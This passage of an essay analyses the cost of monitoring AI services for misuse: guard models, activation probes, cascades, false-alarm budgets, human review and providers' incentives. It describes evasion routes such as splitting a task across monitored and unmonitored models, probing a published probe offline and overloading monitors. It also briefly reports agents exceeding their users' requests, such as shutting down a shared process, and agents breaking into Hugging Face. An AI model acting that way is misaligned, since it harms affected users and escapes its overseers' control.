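| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | 75% | 4.1% |

Counting the answers as well makes little difference. For an exchange of average length in Anthropic's 2025 sample, the guard would add 67 percent to the full price of using Haiku 5.5.

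The minimum cost of monitoring is higher if the guard writes out its reasoning. On one day, OpenRouter recorded 308 million tokens of prompts to the guard, 35.9 million tokens of reasoning and 7.6 million tokens of verdicts. At list prices, and if reasoning is priced like other output, the prompts cost $23 and the reasoning and verdicts cost another $13. The total is about $0.12 per million prompt tokens, which is more than Haiku 5.5's input price.

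The minimum computing that monitoring adds, as a share of what the service already uses, depends on how large the guard model is relative to the model it monitors. A guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 1 percent as much computing per token as a model that uses 400 billion, and half as much as a model that uses 8 billion. A provider could train a smaller guard for its smallest model, but the guard would still have to be capable enough to detect misuse in a request, which is no easier when the monitored model is small.

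Low traffic makes the problem worse. A chip that rents for $2 an hour costs $48 a day, more than the guard's receipts on OpenRouter that day, which were about $36. A small host that dedicated a chip to its guard would pay for it around the clock, even if the guard was idle most of the time. It could instead rent a guard by the token, but would then pay another company's markup.

### What probes change, and for whom

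Even on a smaller model, a probe still adds well under a hundredth of a percent to the computing, because the model produces fewer activations and the probe shrinks with it.

The second stage of the cascade still has a minimum cost, however. Anthropic's production system passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5, which costs $1 per million input tokens. If that classifier read 5.5 percent of the traffic to Haiku 5.5, it would add 55 percent to the input price, because it costs ten times as much per token as Haiku 5.5. A classifier built from Haiku 5.5 itself would add 5.5 percent. To reduce the added cost to 1 percent, the provider would have to either escalate only 1 percent of the traffic to that classifier, letting more attacks past the probe, or use a smaller model for the second stage.

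A company can use a probe only if it runs the model, because the probe reads the model's activations and a reseller that buys access through an API receives only text. A company that hosts an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, can read the activations. McKenzie and colleagues built their probes on an open Llama model, so large developers aren't the only ones who can use the technique. But the host still needs labeled examples, software that extracts the activations without slowing the model down, and someone to test the probe against attacks before customers try them.

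A host also has to repeat much of this work for every model, which puts small hosts at a serious disadvantage. Suppose training and testing a probe costs $50,000, and a host earns a 20 percent margin on a model that sells for $0.10 per million tokens. If the model handles a trillion tokens a day, the host earns $20,000 a day and recovers the cost of the probe in two and a half days. At a billion tokens a day, it earns $20 a day and needs almost seven years to recover the cost, and few models stay in use that long.

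The developer of an open-weight model could solve part of this by publishing a probe with the parameters for every host to use. But attackers could download it too, and test their prompts against it in private until one got through. Hosts could make this harder by retraining the published probe on their own data, which would cost much less than training one from scratch. The probe may also be less accurate on versions of the model that customers have modified, since further training changes the activations.

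### Free chat

A free service has no revenue, so it has no margin to compare with the cost of monitoring. The company pays for the service to attract customers, and on a fixed budget, monitoring reduces the number of people it can serve. An overhead of 1 percent reduces that number by 1 percent, and an overhead of 23.7 percent reduces it by 19 percent.

Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took at most $640 million of computing in the first half of 2026, or about 27 percent as much as serving paying customers. Monitoring it would have cost up to $6.4 million at the lower overhead and $152 million at the higher one. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $273 million more on marketing and advertising in those six months than in the same period of 2025. That increase alone is more than the cost of monitoring free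 users with the more expensive system, so Anthropic can afford to monitor them.

If free users and paying customers use the same model, the provider can also monitor both with the same probe, so free users add only computing and review costs. A provider that gives free users a smaller model needs another probe, but a popular free chatbot has more than enough traffic to justify one.

Free chat is in one respect easier to monitor than some of the most profitable business. Anthropic keeps individual users' conversations, so a monitor can link them over several weeks, while for a large customer with zero data retention it may have only the current request. But someone banned from a free account can easily open another, so each ban protects the provider less and the provider has more accounts to link.

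### Batch work, cached text and subscriptions

A company can lower its price because the service costs less to run or because it accepts a smaller profit. Only a lower running cost raises monitoring overhead as a percentage of serving cost. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) notes that a price list doesn't show which is the case. Anthropic attributed its September 2026 price cuts partly to better efficiency and said it made them "while preserving our margins" (quoted by Tom's Hardware). If that is accurate, its serving costs fell.

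Batch work is cheap mainly because the provider can run it whenever chips are free, and it can run the monitor the same way. At half price, Opus 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens. A Haiku 5.5 monitor would add 5 percent to that at full price, or 2.5 percent at half price, the same as for ordinary requests. The provider can also finish its checks before releasing any results, without making anyone wait noticeably longer. Batch work should therefore be one of the easier services to monitor thoroughly, but Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards don't automatically cover batch results.

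Cached text on Opus 5.5 costs $0.20 per million tokens, so a guard that reread all of it at a full price of $0.075 per million would add 37.5 percent to that part of the bill. A guard that judged only new messages could skip the cached text and add nothing to that part. The discount therefore doesn't make basic monitoring less affordable, but it raises the relative cost of monitoring for a provider that rereads history without a cache for the monitor.

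Subscriptions have a different problem, because the customer pays a fixed fee however much the model processes. Digiday puts usage fees at $13.1 billion of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, which leaves about $3.2 billion for subscriptions. The coding session that tokenscope analyzed would have cost $1,278 at list prices. If serving it cost 15 percent of that, or $192, one session would use up nearly all of a hypothetical $200 monthly fee. Monitoring at 1 percent of the serving cost would add $1.92. Such a subscriber may well be unprofitable, but monitoring would add very little to the loss, and providers save far more by limiting heavy use than they would by weakening monitoring.

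### Resellers

Cloud companies that resell Claude take a large cut. Digiday attributes $2.7 billion of the increase in Anthropic's sales and marketing costs to their fees, so Anthropic paid them more in the first half of 2026 than the $2.38 billion it spent serving all its paying customers. Tom's Hardware finds that the company kept 66 cents of each dollar after partner fees and marketing, compared with 85 cents before them.

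Those fees reduce Anthropic's profit on a sale without changing the cost of monitoring it. Suppose a customer pays $100, the reseller keeps $25 and serving costs $15. Monitoring that adds 1 percent to the serving cost still costs 15 cents, but it comes out of the remaining $60 instead of the $85 that would remain without a reseller. On cost grounds, a provider would have little reason to monitor resold traffic less closely than traffic it sells directly.

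A small software company that builds a product on Claude has less money to spare for monitoring. If it pays Anthropic $90 of every $100 it earns, a second monitor that added 2.5 percent to that bill would take $2.25 of its remaining $10. It can often do without one, because Anthropic's classifiers already check the requests. But when thousands of people use the product through one API account, Anthropic's monitors may be unable to tell whether two related requests came from the same person. The company could attach a random but consistent identifier to each user's requests, which costs almost nothing and doesn't reveal anyone's name. A reseller that exists to hide its users from the provider won't do that, and can make up as many identifiers as it likes.

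### Hosts of open-weight models

Most independent hosts are private companies that don't publish their margins, and a low price is poor evidence of a low margin. DeepSeek, which releases its models' parameters and also serves them itself, charges far less than Anthropic. On the day for which it published figures, its gross margin would have been about 85 percent if every customer had paid list price. Its actual revenue was much lower, but about a fifth of the list-price total would have been enough for a 20 percent margin. A 1 percent monitoring overhead on its serving cost that day would have been $871, and a 23.7 percent overhead about $20,600.

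Independent hosts have less room to pay for monitoring than the developer, because several of them may sell exactly the same model and customers can easily switch to the cheapest. That competition would make it hard to sustain a separate guard that reads all traffic. A probe on a popular model, however, might raise the cost of a million tokens only from 8 cents to 8.08, so price competition doesn't explain its absence. False alarms are probably the stronger deterrent. A customer whose harmless requests keep failing can quickly get the same model from another host, whereas a customer who leaves Anthropic has to give up Claude.

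Hosts' terms of use commonly forbid illegal activity and let the host close offending accounts, but they don't commit it to looking for misuse. A host that promises not to store prompts, as many business customers want, can also judge only one request at a time. OpenRouter sells gpt-oss-safeguard as one model among many, for customers who want to filter their own traffic. This helps a company worried about what its users type into its chatbot, but it doesn't stop a customer from misusing another model directly, because that customer can choose not to buy the safeguard model.

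Monitoring by hosts can't stop someone who is willing to run the model without them. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on two H100 chips. At $2 an hour each, the chips rent for $96 a day, with no monitor unless the user installs one. That is a small expense for a criminal group, although setting up the software takes some skill. A host's monitor therefore mostly affects people who lack that skill or aren't careful enough to avoid monitoring, and many offenders are careless.

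### Whether misuse moves to the least monitored service

If one provider blocks a request, the sender can try another. Some argue that spending on monitoring an expensive model therefore partly just moves misuse to a cheap one, so safety depends on the least careful company. The usual reply is that cheap models are less capable of serious harm, so forcing an attacker to use one still limits the damage. Both arguments are partly right, because some kinds of misuse require a more capable model than others.

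Spam, romance scams and simple phishing emails require large amounts of fluent text. Cheap models write well enough for this, and their low price is an advantage to someone who wants a million messages. There is therefore little reason to expect better monitoring of Opus or Fable to reduce this misuse overall. It is also among the easiest kinds of misuse to detect at low cost, because a provider can count near-identical requests from an account.

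If only the best models can help with a biological weapon or an attack on a well-defended network, then monitoring for these misuses matters most on the services with the highest prices and margins, and cheap services can reasonably do less of it.

This protection doesn't last, because model prices fall quickly. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of at least 9 a year on every test it examined. Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic reported an overhead of about 1 percent, cost $15 per million input tokens in May 2025. At the slowest of those rates, a model of the same ability would cost about $1.67 a year later and 19 cents after two years. A guard priced at $0.075 per million input tokens would add 0.5 percent to the first price, 4.5 percent to the second and 40 percent to the third. Guards get cheaper as well, so the actual increase should be smaller.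 But a model that needed monitoring at $15 would be no less dangerous at 19 cents, and many more companies could afford to offer it.

An attacker can also split a task between services, using a strong, closely monitored model for the difficult but innocent-looking parts and a weak, unmonitored model for the parts the first would refuse. Neither provider would have a record of the whole task, and the weak model's limitations would matter less because it would do only the easy parts.

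Providers can't easily measure how much misuse moves elsewhere, since each can observe only its own traffic. A provider that introduces a classifier and then records fewer attacks can't tell whether the attackers gave up, found a way around it or went to another service. Even if most of them went elsewhere, the monitor may have slowed them down, raised their expenses or left them with worse results. A model's ability is a better guide than its price or margin for dividing a limited monitoring budget. A free service that runs a leading model needs nearly the same protection as the paid version, while a small model that can do little harm may need only a probe, account-level counts and occasional checks of a random sample.

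## How do providers decide how much to monitor?

No major AI provider appears to publish a monitoring budget or a rule for setting one. OpenAI's 16 percent and Anthropic's 1 percent are what particular systems used, and neither company has said it was aiming for that amount. Their documents suggest that a provider first decides which models and kinds of harm need close monitoring, then how many harmless requests it is willing to flag. Those two decisions mostly determine the computing bill. For a large provider with an efficient cascade, that bill is probably smaller than the cost of having people review the flags, and much smaller than the revenue from customers the provider cuts off for breaking its rules.

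### What triggers closer monitoring

Large developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to stronger protections once a model can do certain dangerous things. These include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In May 2025, Anthropic applied a stricter standard to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a biological or chemical weapon. That standard included the classifiers for those weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent two months later.

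These frameworks specify when a company must strengthen its safeguards, but not how much it must spend on them. Anthropic's policy at the time required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. A company can meet that requirement with an expensive or a cheap system, and Anthropic later cut the cost of its weapons classifiers about 29-fold while covering the same subjects.

A threshold also makes monitoring jump suddenly, although the danger presumably grows gradually from one model to the next. Some thresholds also have little to do with customers. Rijo quotes a warning in Anthropic's amended share filing that the company "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. That threshold concerns AI speeding up research, so crossing it need not lead to closer monitoring of customers.

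Companies also choose which subjects to monitor most closely, and they seem to choose by severity more than by frequency. Fraud must be far more common than attempts to make nerve gas, but Anthropic built its best-documented classifiers for weapons and only later extended them to cyberattacks. Sometimes a company designates specific models for extra monitoring, as Anthropic did when it began keeping 30 days of text for Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

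Incidents also affect how much providers monitor. OpenAI widened its internal monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Monitoring budgets therefore probably grow more in response to worrying test results or embarrassing failures than by a yearly formula.

### An allowance for false alarms

A company has to choose the score at which its monitor flags something. Cunningham and colleagues started from the rate of false alarms they would accept. They ran their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and chose the threshold at which the system would refuse 0.1 percent of them. With 100,000 conversations, that means finding the score that only 100 of them exceed. The team then had people attack the system to find out how much protection that threshold gave.

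In their two-stage cascade, the 0.1 percent allowance applied only to the second classifier. They set the first to catch nearly all known attacks, and that setting determined the escalation rate, so they didn't have to choose a computing budget in advance. A company with a fixed budget would have to start from the escalation rate it could afford and accept whatever attacks the first stage missed.

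Computing cost still influenced the design. Cunningham and colleagues write that overhead and a 0.38 percent refusal rate "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system. This is the closest Anthropic has come to publishing a limit on overhead. It evidently considered 23.7 percent a serious obstacle and about 1 percent acceptable, but its limit could be anywhere in the wide range between them.

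An allowance for wrong refusals set on one collection of conversations doesn't carry over exactly to another. Two systems had the same 0.1 percent allowance on WildChat, but one refused about twice as much live traffic as the other. Wrong refusals also fall unevenly across users. At the production system's rate of 0.05 percent, a person who sends ten requests a day would get a wrong refusal about once in seven months, while a company whose software sends 2,000 a day would get one every day.

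Pramod and colleagues turn the same approach into a formal problem. They assume that whoever runs the monitor has a fixed budget for false alarms, so the monitor should flag as many attacks as possible at the right time while keeping the share of harmless transcripts it flags under a limit. They note that the flagging threshold can be set to match the number of flags people can review. They also note that no list of forbidden purposes is complete, so a monitor that does well on a benchmark will probably do worse against inventive attackers. A provider that sets its budget from benchmark results is therefore likely to set it too low.

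### When more depth is worth the cost

In principle, a provider should keep adding monitoring as long as each addition prevents more harm than it costs:

extra attacks stopped × harm per attack > added computing + added review + business lost to false alarms

The first term is smaller than the number of extra attacks the monitor catches, because some of those attacks would have failed anyway and some of the attackers will get what they want from another provider.

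If the invented provider that spends $200 million a year on serving handled only 200-step agent sessions, reading each message once would add 0.2 percent to its serving cost. Rereading the whole history at every step, with a cache, would add 2.3 percent, or $4.2 million a year more than reading each message once. In the Oxford tests, a monitor given the whole conversation caught 96 percent of decomposition attacks, compared with 78 percent for one given only the current message. If the provider faced 1,000 such attacks a year and got the same improvement, it would catch 180 more of them, at about $23,000 each.

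That price is worth paying to stop the theft of a company's customer records, but it is far too high for stopping a batch of spam. It is also an underestimate, because the Oxford monitors could flag up to 10 percent of harmless transcripts, and the $4.2 million doesn't include the cost of reviewing them.

The provider doesn't have to monitor everyone equally closely. If nearly all the attacks came from the 10% of sessions in which agents used security tools, rereading only those sessions would cost $420,000 and lower the cost to about $2,300 per extra attack caught. The same logic supports cascades, account scores and closer monitoring of the most capable models.

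The rule is hardest to apply to the most severe harms. If a catastrophe would do $10 billion of damage, spending $4.2 million a year to prevent it is justified if the spending lowers its yearly probability by at least 0.042 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,400. Nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of something that has never happened, and two well-informed people's estimates of it could easily differ by a factor of ten. Capability thresholds and lists of dangerous subjects are cruder than this calculation, but a provider can tell whether it has followed them.

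The rule also depends on whose harm counts. If an attacker steals a bank's records, the bank bears most of the loss, while the AI provider bears only its own losses from lawsuits, departing customers and bad publicity. A provider that expects to bear 5 percent of the harm will stop adding depth when another dollar of monitoring prevents less than $20 of damage. Society as a whole would be better off if the provider continued until another dollar prevented only $1 of damage.

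### Getting the most from a fixed budget

A provider that has set a budget still has to decide which cases to send to its expensive monitor. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) study a cascade with a probe and a larger model, called the expert. With their method, a provider can either cap the share of inputs that go to the expert and get the best accuracy available under that cap, or fix the accuracy it needs and make as few expert calls as possible.

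McKenzie and colleagues sent the expert the inputs that the probe was least certain about. This wastes money when the expert is no better than the probe at judging those inputs. Pona and colleagues instead train a second small probe to predict how much the expert would help, measured as the probability the expert assigns to the correct answer minus the probability the first probe assigns to it. If the first probe assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.3 and the expert assigns it 0.9, the benefit is 0.6. A negative value means the expert would make the result worse.

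In one example, the probe correctly rated a radiology report on an injured wrist as low-stakes. The older method, which escalates inputs when the probe is uncertain, sent the report to the expert, which wrongly rated it as high-stakes with near certainty. In another example, someone asked how to damage a person's car, and the probe gave the wrong rating with high confidence. The older method didn't escalate the request because the probe's uncertainty was low, but the new method did.

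To stay within the budget, Pona and colleagues try thresholds on a separate sample, starting with the one that escalates least, and stop when a statistical test can no longer confirm that the escalation rate will stay under the cap. In their experiments, this gave 90 percent confidence that the rate would stay under the cap. With Gemma 3 27B as the expert and a cap of 35 percent of inputs, their method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the older method based on uncertainty. It also left part of the budget unused when further calls to the expert didn't help, whereas the older method always used its full quota.

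The gain is modest, and the test conditions were favorable. Anthropic's probe escalated 5.5 percent of live traffic, near the bottom of the range that Pona and colleagues tested. Half the inputs in their test sets were high-stakes, as in McKenzie and colleagues' tests. The cap also limits the number of calls, not tokens, which matters when prompts vary greatly in length.

Guaranteeing a cost is much easier than guaranteeing safety. For a cost guarantee, a provider needs only a sample of its own traffic, which is plentiful unless its customers have zero data retention. Guaranteeing safety requires correctly labeled examples of misuse, and real ones are rare. Overall accuracy is a poor target because, if one session in 100,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99.999 percent of the time. The provider would have to set a target for the share of attacks caught, and collect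 enough real attacks to test whether the monitor meets it.

Both guarantees also assume that future traffic resembles the sample. This is reasonable for ordinary customers from one week to the next, but not for attackers who are trying to find out what the probe misses.

### When chips are scarce

Anthropic's misuse monitors run on scarce chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. The company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Anthropic expects to rent more short-term capacity soon.

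Limited resources are a weak argument for monitoring less when monitoring adds about 1 percent to serving cost. By the earlier estimate, that overhead came to about $25 million in the third quarter, or 0.25 percent of the $9.9 billion. A 23.7 percent overhead would have taken 6 percent of it, enough to make the managers of research and sales object.

Monitoring is also hard to plan for. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), Anthropic arranges its long-term computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. Nobody knows that far ahead what the next models will be able to do or which attacks people will try on them. If a new threat calls for a much more expensive monitor next month, the provider has to find the chips at short notice. A provider could avoid this by reserving some capacity for monitoring, but leaving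 chips idle is expensive when customers are waiting to use them.

Monitors that read stored transcripts compete less with customers for chips, because they can run when demand is low. A monitor that must approve an answer before the user gets it needs chips even at the busiest hour of the day. A provider short of chips will therefore be tempted to move monitoring from live checks to later review, even where only a live check could prevent the harm.

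The provider also has to decide what to do when a live monitor crashes or runs out of capacity. It can hold the answer back, which annoys customers, or send it unchecked, which gives attackers a reason to overload the monitor. The data company Snowflake has built a system to monitor AI agents that reports a malformed or missing verdict as a failure, never as a sign that the session was harmless. The system puts checks that can be retried back in a queue. That works for later reviews, but a customer waiting for an answer can't be delayed for long.

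### When people are the tighter limit

Suppose a provider handles a million sessions a day, each 50,000 tokens long, and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 90 percent of the harmful sessions and flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 9 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones every day.

At $0.075 per million tokens, reading everything once costs $3,750 a day. If a person spends ten minutes on each flag, review takes about 168 hours a day. At $60 an hour, that costs about $10,000, nearly three times as much as the computing. The provider needs 21 reviewers working eight hours every day, or about 30 if they have weekends off. They will open more than a hundred sessions for every real attack.

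Ten minutes per session is also optimistic, because a session of 50,000 tokens contains about 37,500 words and would take two and a half hours to read in full. The estimate holds only if software shows the reviewer the suspicious passages. Having people read every flagged session in full would cost about $150,000 a day.

Everything depends on the false-positive rate:

| Harmless sessions flagged | Flags per day | Hours of review | Cost of review | Flags that are real attacks |
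|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 16,700 | $1,000,000 | 0.009% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,670 | $100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 168 | $10,090 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 109 | 18 | $1,090 | 8% |

The table assumes the monitor catches 90 percent of attacks at every false-positive rate. In practice, lowering that rate would usually make the monitor catch fewer attacks. The first row uses the rate that Pramod and colleagues allowed in their main tests. It shows how far those tests are from a system that sends every flag to a person.

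A provider can also start with its number of reviewers and calculate how many sessions its monitor can flag. Ten reviewers working eight hours a day can handle 480 flags. If the provider has a million sessions a day, the number of reviewers limits the monitor to flagging at most 0.048 percent of them, however large the computing budget.

Buying more computing is often the cheapest way to reduce reviewers' workload. Having Claude Opus 5.5 reread all 1,009 flagged sessions before any person does would cost about $200 a day at $4 per million input tokens. Suppose it clears 90 percent of the false alarms and wrongly clears 5 percent of the real attacks. Each day, reviewers then get about 109 sessions and the cost of their time falls by about $9,000, but the provider misses one more attack roughly every two days. Whether the savings justify the missed attacks depends on the kind of attack. If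 the misuse involves weapons, the provider might prefer to pay people to review every flagged session.

Rereading all the traffic is harder to justify. A second reading by the small monitor costs another $3,750, so it pays for itself in saved staff time only if it removes at least 375 of the 1,000 false alarms.

Google's tests on Gemini offer a rough way to put a dollar value on a missed attack. Its researchers weighted wrongly flagging an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as missing an attack. If those weights apply to percentages and only 1 session in 100,000 is harmful, a single missed attack still counts for far more than a single false alarm. In a million sessions, 10 of them harmful, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate adds 1,000 false alarms. That counts as much as missing another 1% of attacks, which is a tenth of one attack. One missed attack therefore counts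 as much as 10,000 false alarms, or $100,000 of reviewers' time at the rates used here. Google presumably chose the weights to compare monitors and not to value attacks, but any threshold for flagging implies a value of this kind.

### What reviewers find

Snowflake has published one of the few counts of what people found when they checked a monitor's flags. Its system looks for dangerous activity across an agent's whole session, and the company tested it on a sample of its own internal data. Reviewers went through 610 flagged sessions:

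| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 21 | 3.4% |
| Possible | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needed more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorized engineering or security work | 561 | 92% |

Even if every unresolved case were real, only 8 percent of the flags would be correct. If each flag took ten minutes and $10 to review, the review would have cost $6,100, or about $290 per confirmed case. Snowflake cautions that the results do not measure accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers used a strict standard. The confirmed cases are also not all misuse by people, since some involve agents that went beyond what their users had asked for.

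Most false alarms came from legitimate work that looked like an attack, such as checking permissions or reviewing a system's defenses. The monitor's confidence poorly predicted which flags were correct. Reviewers needed to know who had asked for the work and whether that person had permission.

A second post from Snowflake shows how much this knowledge helps. In about 6,000 sessions by staff whose job was to attack the company's systems, the monitor at first found risky activity by every one of them. After it took into account what they had permission to do, it issued no alerts. In a separate trial with about 12,000 sessions from ordinary engineers, it flagged three people. One flag was right, because an agent had shut down a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two people had been doing normal development work that resembled network mapping.

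Snowflake now runs the system on about 18,000 sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2 percent of them. That is at most 36 flags a day, or six hours of work for one person. At the same rate, a provider with a million sessions a day would have up to 2,000 flags to review each day, enough work for more than 40 people.

An AI provider would also struggle to match Snowflake's accuracy, because an employer can look up whether someone is a penetration tester and the provider usually can't. Besides privacy, this is a practical reason to have business customers review their own flags, at least when the customer is honest.

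### Customers who break the rules and pay

When monitoring works, it also costs the provider revenue from the paying customers it catches. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) explains that the estimate in Anthropic's share filing covers the first nine months of 2026 and counts revenue recorded before Anthropic limited or ended these customers' access. Many reports have shortened the estimate to "5 to 7 percent of revenue from misuse," but the amended filing describes the customers more broadly, as those Anthropic identified as violating its "usage policies or commercial terms."

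A company can break Anthropic's commercial terms without harming anyone, for example by reselling access without permission or using Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. A Barron's article published in Mint suggests that the total probably includes other AI developers that train their models on Claude's answers. The filing doesn't name the customers, and published accounts of it don't divide the revenue by type of violation, so the figure can't show how much of Anthropic's traffic is dangerous. The estimate also leaves out violators Anthropic hasn't found, so it could rise as monitoring improves, even if customers behave no worse.

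Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) converts the percentages into $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion, using nine-month revenue of $33.242 billion. A 1 percent monitoring overhead over the same period would have cost roughly $49 million, if serving took the same share of revenue throughout. The revenue from these customers was at least 34 times that amount. If a company monitored less to save money, it would therefore gain far more by keeping revenue from undetected violators than by using fewer chips for monitoring.

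Several things weaken this apparently strong incentive to monitor badly. Anthropic has more demand than computing capacity, so when it cuts off one customer, it can often sell the same capacity to another. Vedomosti describes a market of intermediaries who constantly look for replacements for blocked accounts, so some of the lost revenue returns under other names. Some violations also hurt Anthropic directly. For example, a rival that trains a model on Claude's answers may later take customers worth much more than the fees it paid.

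A provider's incentive to monitor therefore depends on who the misuse harms. It has good commercial reasons to catch a competitor copying its model, but weaker ones to catch a paying customer who defrauds strangers, because the provider collects the fees and the strangers bear the loss. A company could spend heavily on enforcement and still do little about misuse that harms outsiders, and a total for all violations wouldn't show this.

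Anthropic has nevertheless acted in ways that cost it money. It expanded its systems for detecting violations in August and September 2026, expects the violators' share of revenue to shrink, and warns investors that growth may suffer. In September 2025 it barred companies with majority owners in China and other unsupported countries. An executive estimated the effect on revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars," according to CNA's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. Anthropic's revenue was $2.5 billion in the first nine months of that year, so even $200 million would have equaled 8 percent of it. But that ban was based on who owned the customer, and a company can enforce much of such a rule by checking corporate records, without reading any conversations.

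### Good customers and competitors

A provider loses very little in fees when it refuses a harmless request. In the example with a million sessions, 50,000 input tokens on Opus 5.5 cost the customer 20 cents, so refusing 1,000 harmless sessions a day would lose about $200 a day. The provider can lose far more if the customer leaves. According to Rijo, Anthropic had about 250 customers that each brought in more than $10 million over the year to September 2026. That revenue from just one of them would cover the cost of reading all the traffic in the example for more than seven years.

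A provider will therefore worry much more about false alarms that repeatedly affect one large customer than about the same number spread across a million people. The provider can improve its monitoring if it learns what the customer does and adjusts its classifiers. It can also exempt the customers who pay most, but then a thief with a large company's access key would be exempt too.

Competition adds to the pressure, because a customer who dislikes one provider's monitoring can switch to another provider. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the data-retention rule for Fable among the reasons Anthropic had a difficult third quarter, along with unpopular models and a strong release from OpenAI. No one can separate the rule's effects from those of the other causes, but Anthropic later found a way to leave the data with its business customers.

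Mowshowitz also reads the filing as showing that Anthropic won't slow its development of new models unless the rest of the industry does too. The same reasoning applies to any monitoring that customers dislike. Each provider might accept stricter monitoring if all providers had to do it, but hesitate to go first. This reasoning applies much less to a probe that adds 1 percent to serving cost and refuses one request in 2,000, because few customers would notice.

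### Liability and law

Lawsuits could make providers count harm to strangers as a cost of their own, but only if courts hold them responsible for what customers do with a model. Until there are more rulings, a provider can only guess at that cost. Monitoring may even increase its legal risk. If a monitor flagged an attack and nobody reviewed the flag for a week, the victim's lawyers would have a written record of the failure. A company that didn't monitor could say it didn't know about the attack, although a court might consider the lack of monitoring negligent. US law already creates a similar asymmetry for child sexual abuse material, which online services must report if they know about it but don't have to search for.

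Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Directors can use this duty to defend monitoring that lowers profits, but it doesn't require them to spend any particular amount.

Regulators haven't set an amount either. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can comply. It lists monitoring inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard, and it commits companies that sign to provide appropriate staff, money and computing to manage these risks. Each company decides what is appropriate, though a regulator can disagree. Fines can reach 3 percent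 of worldwide annual revenue. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that would be about $1 billion, or roughly 20 times the cost of a 1 percent monitoring overhead.

The US government's testing framework, which grew out of a June 2026 executive order, is voluntary and concerns access to models before release. The government hasn't published the framework's details, and nothing public about it specifies how much providers should monitor traffic after release.

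California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It doesn't specify how much traffic they must monitor or how much they must spend. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, less than the $1.4 million a year it costs to read all the traffic in the example. Because the law makes a company's promises enforceable, it gives the company a reason to promise little. A developer that publicly committed to spending 5 percent of serving cost on monitors, or to reviewing every flag within a day, would risk penalties it could avoid by promising "appropriate" monitoring. That may be one reason no one publishes a budget.
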